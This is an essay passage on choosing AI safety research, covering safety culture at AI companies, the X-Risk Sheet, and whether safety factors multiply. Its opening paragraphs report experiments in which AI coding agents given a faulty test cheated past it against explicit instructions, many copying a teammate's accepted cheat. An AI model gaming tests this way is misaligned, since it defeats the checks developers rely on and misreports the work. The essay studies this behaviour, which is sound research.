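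*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on norms with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions prohibited tricks to get past the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. Most agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, and 7% of them cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

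An accepted cheat gives other agents both a method and permission. To separate the two, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. When it was labeled "accepted", 96% copied it, and 68% still did when a line was added about an audit reversing the acceptance. Approval therefore mattered, but many agents needed only the example. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway.

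A warning from an honest agent helped most if it came before the cheat was accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not show whether the cheat was acceptable, compared with 82% when the record marked it as accepted. NASA's managers similarly got used to foam strikes. A bad norm does not affect every model equally, since Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

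Both sets of experiments show that roles and norms can change a group's behaviour even when its members stay the same, but the experiments don't measure how human developers behave. The agents in a team were copies of one model working on short tasks, with no salaries to protect and no option to resign. Language models learn from human writing and from training that rewards answers people like, so they may imitate human conformity or exaggerate it. The results apply more directly to companies that use teams of agents to build or check their software, because those agents are part of the sociotechnical system.

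### Inside AI companies

Evidence about the companies is mostly testimony and stated policy. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 after leading its work on aligning future models, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, in a statement reproduced in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken". According to Digital Market Reports, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

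Leike and Robinson could see things that outsiders can't, and their complaints came more than two years apart. But people who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff, and contented colleagues have little reason to speak publicly. Leike's remark about computing power is more useful testimony than the word "broken", because an investigator could check it against OpenAI's records.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is unusually specific about culture. Companies can sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In its safety and security chapter, which covers the most advanced models, signatories commit to promoting a "healthy risk culture". The code's examples include leaders explaining the company's safety framework to staff, staff being free to challenge decisions about risk, and risk assessors having enough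 independence. Another example is an anonymous survey showing that staff feel able to raise concerns, which is similar to a safety-climate questionnaire. A company could adopt all of these measures and still ignore the concerns its staff raise.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* compares companies more systematically. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, had outside experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. In governance and accountability, the category closest to Hendrycks and Mazeika's diffuse factors, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba a D−, and the other four companies failed. No company scored above D+ for existential safety.

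There has been little sign of general improvement since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). Anthropic's governance grade rose from B− to B, but OpenAI's fell from C+ to C. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute also found that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments. The grades are expert judgements about a mixture of policies, practices and current harms, and the index does not test whether a better governance grade means a lower chance of catastrophe.

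To test that, researchers would need to measure culture at many companies and then record serious incidents. If the correlation were the −0.24 that Beus and colleagues found for injuries, they would need about 130 companies for an 80% chance of detecting it, but the index covers nine. Comparing teams within a company, as Zohar and Polachek did, would be more practical. But those teams would have the same leaders and competitors, so researchers would learn little about the effects of leadership or competition.

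## Consequences for choosing safety research

Researchers have to choose projects long before anyone could finish such a study. To help them, Hendrycks and Mazeika designed the X-Risk Sheet, a set of 15 questions that authors answer and attach to a paper. Authors name the hazards and failure modes their work affects directly and, separately, the contributing factors it affects diffusely. They also describe a scenario in which the research could save many lives and one way it could bring a catastrophe closer. Eight of the questions are checkboxes for possible weaknesses, such as findings that rest on strong theoretical assumptions.

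### The five completed sheets

The table gives the main answers from the five sheets that Hendrycks and Mazeika completed, two of which were for papers they had helped write.

| Work | Direct effects | Diffuse effects | Possible drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Proxy misspecification | Defence in depth, cost of safety features, monitoring tools, safety culture | Related methods have improved language models in general |
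| Jiminy Cricket, a set of text games that score an agent's morality | Proxy misspecification | Test requirements, standards, safety culture | The experiments needed code that makes a language model run faster |
| Outlier Exposure | Malicious use, colluding AI systems | Monitoring tools, audits, incident reports, study of near-misses | Better detectors could help totalitarian regimes |
| Neural Cleanse, a method of finding and removing hidden triggers in a model | Hidden functions, treacherous turns | Inspection, monitoring tools, transparency, safety culture | Armed forces might trust AI more and use it in weapons |
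| Proof that optimal strategies tend to seek power | Power-seeking, deception | Safety culture, agreement among researchers | None given |

Four of the five sheets list safety culture as a contributing factor, but they include little support for it. The explanation for adversarial training is "field-building through creating a metric", and the whole answer for the proof is "Safety culture, community consensus on the importance of power-seeking". The claim about adversarial training is easier to check, because other researchers did adopt the method as a common baseline. But this adoption shows only that a research topic grew, and developers may be no more careful than before. None of the sheets includes a survey of researchers' attitudes before and after the work.

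A better argument for safety culture comes near the end of the sheet on power-seeking. An AI system that avoids power may be less useful to its owner, just as an employer may not want unambitious staff for certain jobs. Companies under competitive pressure will be tempted to do without the restraint, so Hendrycks and Mazeika write that "a safety culture that deeply ingrains these long-term concerns will be essential". Culture is needed here to make companies accept a direct fix that already exists, even if it makes their systems less useful.

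Hendrycks and Mazeika also use diffuse effects to judge styles of research. They object to attempts to design a perfectly safe AI on paper, partly because such work doesn't improve safety culture among the engineers who will build the real systems. Yet they credit a mathematical proof with improving safety culture. The two judgements are compatible because the proof describes a danger and doesn't propose a design, but readers can't tell whether either is right without a measure of safety culture.

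### Prizes and box-ticking

In 2022 the organisers of the ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, offered $50,000 in prizes for discussing x-risk, the same amount they offered for the best papers. Entrants had to explain how their work related to x-risk and engage with existing arguments about it. The prizes were an attempt to improve a diffuse factor, because they changed researchers' incentives. But they rewarded researchers for describing a remote benefit, which is much easier than producing one.

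On the forum LessWrong, the user Bird Concept compared the sheets to the safety forms that psychology students fill in before running a study, mostly to get permission for what they already meant to do. The example was a sheet in a paper on automated forecasting. The researchers, who included both creators of the X-Risk Sheet, wrote that better forecasts could help political leaders make decisions in a world that AI was changing quickly. Bird Concept had spent about two years building a forecasting platform for questions about AI, and had stopped because the work didn't seem to matter for making AI safe. Bird Concept thought that researchers could claim a safety benefit for almost any AI paper at this level of abstraction, and that widespread use of the sheets would therefore encourage "safetywashing", or presenting ordinary work as safety work.

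Thomas Woodside, who worked for Hendrycks, agreed that people would exploit questionnaires but thought they would exploit conversations and vague blog posts more. A written claim gives critics something specific to attack, because authors can't adjust it to suit each listener as they can in conversation. He would require sheets only for papers that claim to be about safety or seek safety funding, so that other researchers would have no reason to invent a connection to safety.

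Woodside is right that writing down a weak claim is better than leaving it unwritten. But his defence depends on reviewers having the time and evidence to challenge the claim, and the sheet gives them little help with diffuse effects. Its eight boxes cover the technical result, its reliance on people, its commercial cost and its relation to general AI ability, but not the size of a diffuse effect or how anyone would notice it. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that authors say in their overview what would change their minds. Extending this suggestion to the answer about diffuse effects would make that answer easier to dispute.

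### The promise of automated forecasting

The disputed paper, *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), shows how far a technical result can be from the benefit its authors hope for. The researchers collected 6,707 questions from three forecasting tournaments and gave models only the news available before each outcome. On true-or-false questions, their best model was right 65% of the time, compared with 92% for the combined human forecasters and 50% for guessing.

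Models have become far more capable since 2022, but in the sheet Zou and colleagues predicted benefits beyond accuracy. They expected forecasting tools to help legislators, regulators and company managers make better decisions, which would make conflict less likely and so reduce the pressure to build AI weapons. Their experiments did not test whether leaders would consult such a system, decide differently as a result or avoid a conflict.

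Zou and colleagues themselves explain how accurate forecasts could fail to help. Leaders may delay a decision while they wait for a firmer forecast, or treat a 3% chance as no chance at all. Forecasting tournaments also work best for events with a probability between about 5% and 95%, and the most important dangers may be ones nobody thought to ask about. To test whether forecasts improve decisions, researchers could give them to randomly chosen officials and compare those officials' decisions with the decisions of colleagues who didn't receive them.

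It is also unclear how much safety researchers need to contribute. In the 2022 experiments, larger models were more accurate when they could search the news, so commercial development may produce much of the improvement anyway.

### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to compare problems by three criteria. Importance is how much risk would fall if researchers made substantial progress. Neglectedness is how little work others are doing on the problem, and tractability is how much progress extra resources would bring. They recommend considering the product of all three, because an important problem is a poor choice if many people already work on it or nobody can make progress on it.

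They count a problem as more important if it affects many existential failure modes, which favours diffuse work. Suppose one project would completely remove a hazard that makes up 5% of the total risk, and another would reduce every hazard by 10%. The second project is twice as valuable. In general, if a direct project removes a share *f* of a hazard that makes up a share *h* of the total risk, a diffuse project that reduces all hazards by a share *g* is better when:

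g > f × h

The comparison therefore depends on how concentrated the risk is. If deception made up half the total risk, a method that prevented a third of the risk from deception would cut the total by about 17%, more than the 10% improvement. People who expect one failure mode to dominate therefore have good reason to work on it directly. Those who expect many comparable dangers have more reason to work on what the dangers share. The studies of workplaces and AI agents don't provide a value of *g* for an AI company.

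Neglectedness also tends to favour diffuse work, since Hendrycks and Mazeika expect researchers to neglect problems outside their usual skills. Tractability counts against diffuse work, because they think a problem is more likely to be tractable if it has measurable benchmarks on which researchers are making progress. Image recognition has such benchmarks, but a company's willingness to hear bad news does not.

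Hendrycks and Mazeika apply the criteria to 12 research problems in a table, giving each problem one to three dots per criterion. Most get three dots for importance, so the importance ratings hardly help anyone choose between them. Machine learning for cyberdefence and for improving leaders' decisions get only two. All 12 problems are technical, and none concerns safety culture, incentives or the resources of safety teams, although Hendrycks and Mazeika consider these factors crucial elsewhere in the paper.

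Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote for machine-learning researchers and put policy outside the paper's scope, which explains the omission better than a low opinion of such work would. For the same reason, they treat culture mainly as something technical researchers improve by producing good benchmarks and setting precedents. A funder who used the table as a complete list of options would never compare a new anomaly detector with, say, better protection for whistleblowers.

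The ratings are rough estimates from 2022. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that the method suits an individual deciding what to do next, not a grantmaker or a whole research community. If everyone abandoned the crowded problems, those problems would soon be neglected. Hendrycks and Mazeika also warn against dismissing a problem just because other people already work on it.

### Whether safety factors multiply

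In the companion series, Hendrycks and Woodside argue for working on many factors at once because they multiply together. They write that concentrating on the most important factor in effect sets all the others to zero. A technical solution helps little, for example, if it is too expensive to use or if the developer of the most powerful system doesn't care about safety.

Suppose a safeguard has a 0.9 chance of working, a company that has a working safeguard has a 0.5 chance of paying for it, and staff who have it have a 0.2 chance of acting on its warnings. The chance that all three go well is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.09. Adding 0.1 to one factor at a time gives:

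| Factor improved | New value | Chance that all three go well |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard works | 1.0 | 0.100 |
| Company pays for it | 0.6 | 0.108 |
| Staff act on it | 0.3 | 0.135 |

An improvement of a given size adds the most when it is made to the weakest factor. Perfecting the safeguard adds only 0.010, while making the staff slightly more attentive adds 0.045. The best choice also depends on cost. Improving the staff's response adds 2.5 times as much as improving the company's willingness to pay, so it is the better choice only if it costs less than 2.5 times as much.

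A factor that nobody works on normally keeps its present value, so Hendrycks and Woodside go too far when they say that neglected factors fall to zero. If the staff's response stays at 0.2 and the other two factors become perfect, the chance of success more than doubles, from 0.09 to 0.2. It can't rise further unless the staff's response improves.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also say that working on several factors provides defence in depth, but the failure probabilities of independent layers multiply. If three independent safeguards have chances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 of stopping an attack, the attack succeeds only if all three fail, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04. Raising the weakest safeguard's chance by 0.1 reduces this to 0.035, but raising the strongest's by 0.1 reduces it to zero. The risk equation also multiplies its terms, so if a direct fix completely removes the hazard,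 the exposure or the vulnerability, the risk from that hazard disappears, however bad the other terms are.

Complete fixes are rare, and Hendrycks and Mazeika think zero risk is impossible in real systems. Safeguards within one company are also rarely independent, because the same managers fund them and the same staff maintain them. Suppose three safeguards each fail independently in 10% of attacks, so all three fail in 1 of every 1,000. If careless maintenance doubles each failure rate to 20%, all three fail in 8 of every 1,000, even if the failures are otherwise independent. A modest change in one shared condition therefore has a large effect on the whole defence, which is a stronger argument for diffuse work than the claim about zeros.

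### Diversification and specialisation

Hendrycks and Woodside recommend that the field support many lines of research, while individuals specialise in what they can do best. They compare the field to an investor who spreads money over many assets. If all researchers work on the most promising approach and it fails, the field has no other approach to turn to.

An interpretability researcher commenting on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, thought the analogy was mistaken. Investors diversify because they dislike large swings in their wealth, and will accept a lower average return to avoid them. In AI safety the aim is to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible, so there is no separate reason to avoid swings. The researcher argued that the choice of work should depend on what each person is good at and how much each extra person adds to a research area. If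 an approach reduces risk only once it is fully mature, dividing people among many approaches could leave all of them unfinished.

The commenter still leaned towards a varied portfolio because of what researchers would learn from it. A varied portfolio can also raise the chance of success. Suppose there is a 60% chance that approach A will turn out to be the relevant one and a 40% chance that it will be B. Ten researchers working on the relevant approach have a 50% chance of success, so putting all ten on A gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. If five researchers would have a 40% chance, splitting the group evenly gives 40%, whichever approach is relevant. If five would have only a 10% chance, it is better to keep the ten together. Diversification can therefore be worthwhile even for someone who is not risk-averse, but only if the first few researchers in an area achieve a large part of what a bigger group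 would.

In 2022, Hendrycks and Woodside criticised the safety community for having put too much effort into reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, while the wider field was advancing by other methods. Developers now routinely use reinforcement learning to train leading language models. This reversal illustrates how hard it is to predict which methods will succeed, so it is stronger support for the advice to diversify than the original example was.

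Hendrycks and Mazeika also thought the right mixture of targeted and broad safety work depended on timing. Before anyone knew what kind of AI would become powerful, there was little point in designing a safeguard for a particular system, and broad work on people and institutions made more sense. Targeted work becomes easier to test as the technology becomes clearer. But waiting can mean missing important decisions, and they cite a US defence report's estimate that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development.

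### The danger of drift

In the companion series, Hendrycks and Woodside raise a concern similar to Bird Concept's worry about remote benefits. They warn that work less directly connected to its purpose can drift off course, especially when the people doing it don't share the original aim. They say researchers and grantmakers who care about x-risk must keep checking that such work remains relevant. They also reject the idea that complexity makes everything worth funding, since some variables have no real connection to the problem.

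This warning complicates Hendrycks and Mazeika's strategy for improving safety culture, which is to attract mainstream researchers with interesting, well-defined problems that don't require a belief in existential risk. Those researchers are the most likely to continue with a problem after it has stopped being useful, so as the field recruits more of them, it needs to do more to check whether its problems are still worth working on.

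Drift can also affect people who share the aim. In the same LessWrong discussion, one commenter described leaving a well-paid job to become a trainee working on AI policy in the European Parliament, with little idea of how the work would lead to safer AI. Colleagues justified similar choices by saying they were building the field or gaining influence. The commenter accepted that these effects were real but distrusted any project whose immediate effects weren't promising.

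A defender of diffuse work replied that indirect effects are often very large, and mentioned a billionaire who was funding safety research after founding a cryptocurrency exchange. The exchange was evidently FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. A jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. The example shows that an indirect route can have a large effect, but also that the effect can be harmful.

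### Avoiding gains in general ability

Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to limit capabilities externalities, which are increases in general AI ability that safety work causes as a side effect. A more capable model may predict the consequences of its actions better, but it can also do more damage. So if a model has also become more capable, a higher score on a safety test doesn't prove that total risk has fallen.

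Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring a method's effect on both safety and general capabilities. For example, a researcher who improves an anomaly detector should also check whether the method raises accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. They found that more accurate image models tend to be better at detecting anomalies anyway. But the companion series estimates that even a model with perfect accuracy would score only about 88% on a measure of detection where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect, so progress in general ability would still leave a gap for safety researchers to fill.

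Researchers need to divide some goals into parts before they can apply the rule. Truthfulness, for example, combines accuracy, calibration and honesty. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work on the last two, because improving accuracy clearly improves general ability. They are similarly wary of training models on users' preferences, since users prefer smarter models.

In an online discussion of the idea, one critic thought it would be a mistake to avoid all safety work that improves capabilities, because researchers would lose work such as robustness and training on human feedback. That objection applies to the strictest form of the rule, which Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend only to researchers who want to be especially cautious. Their general request is for a better balance between safety and capabilities.

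Even the milder rule makes diffuse factors more important. A company will readily adopt a safety method that also improves its product, whatever its culture. It has less commercial reason to adopt a method that leaves the product unchanged, and a reason to refuse one that makes the product worse, as adversarial training does when it lowers accuracy. Hendrycks and Mazeika accept that a method that makes a company much less competitive may not be viable without firm regulation. Researchers who avoid capabilities externalities therefore depend on others to supply the incentives, rules or safety culture that get their methods used.

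Diffuse work can also have externalities, which are harder to measure because changes in culture have no metric comparable to accuracy. Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledge that even pure safety work could speed up AI, because companies are more likely to release systems that people regard as safe, though they expect this effect to be very small. Zou and colleagues write that safety researchers should stop working on forecasting if gains in general ability prove difficult to avoid. A funder could similarly withdraw support for work on a company's culture if the company began to release models sooner without testing them more thoroughly.
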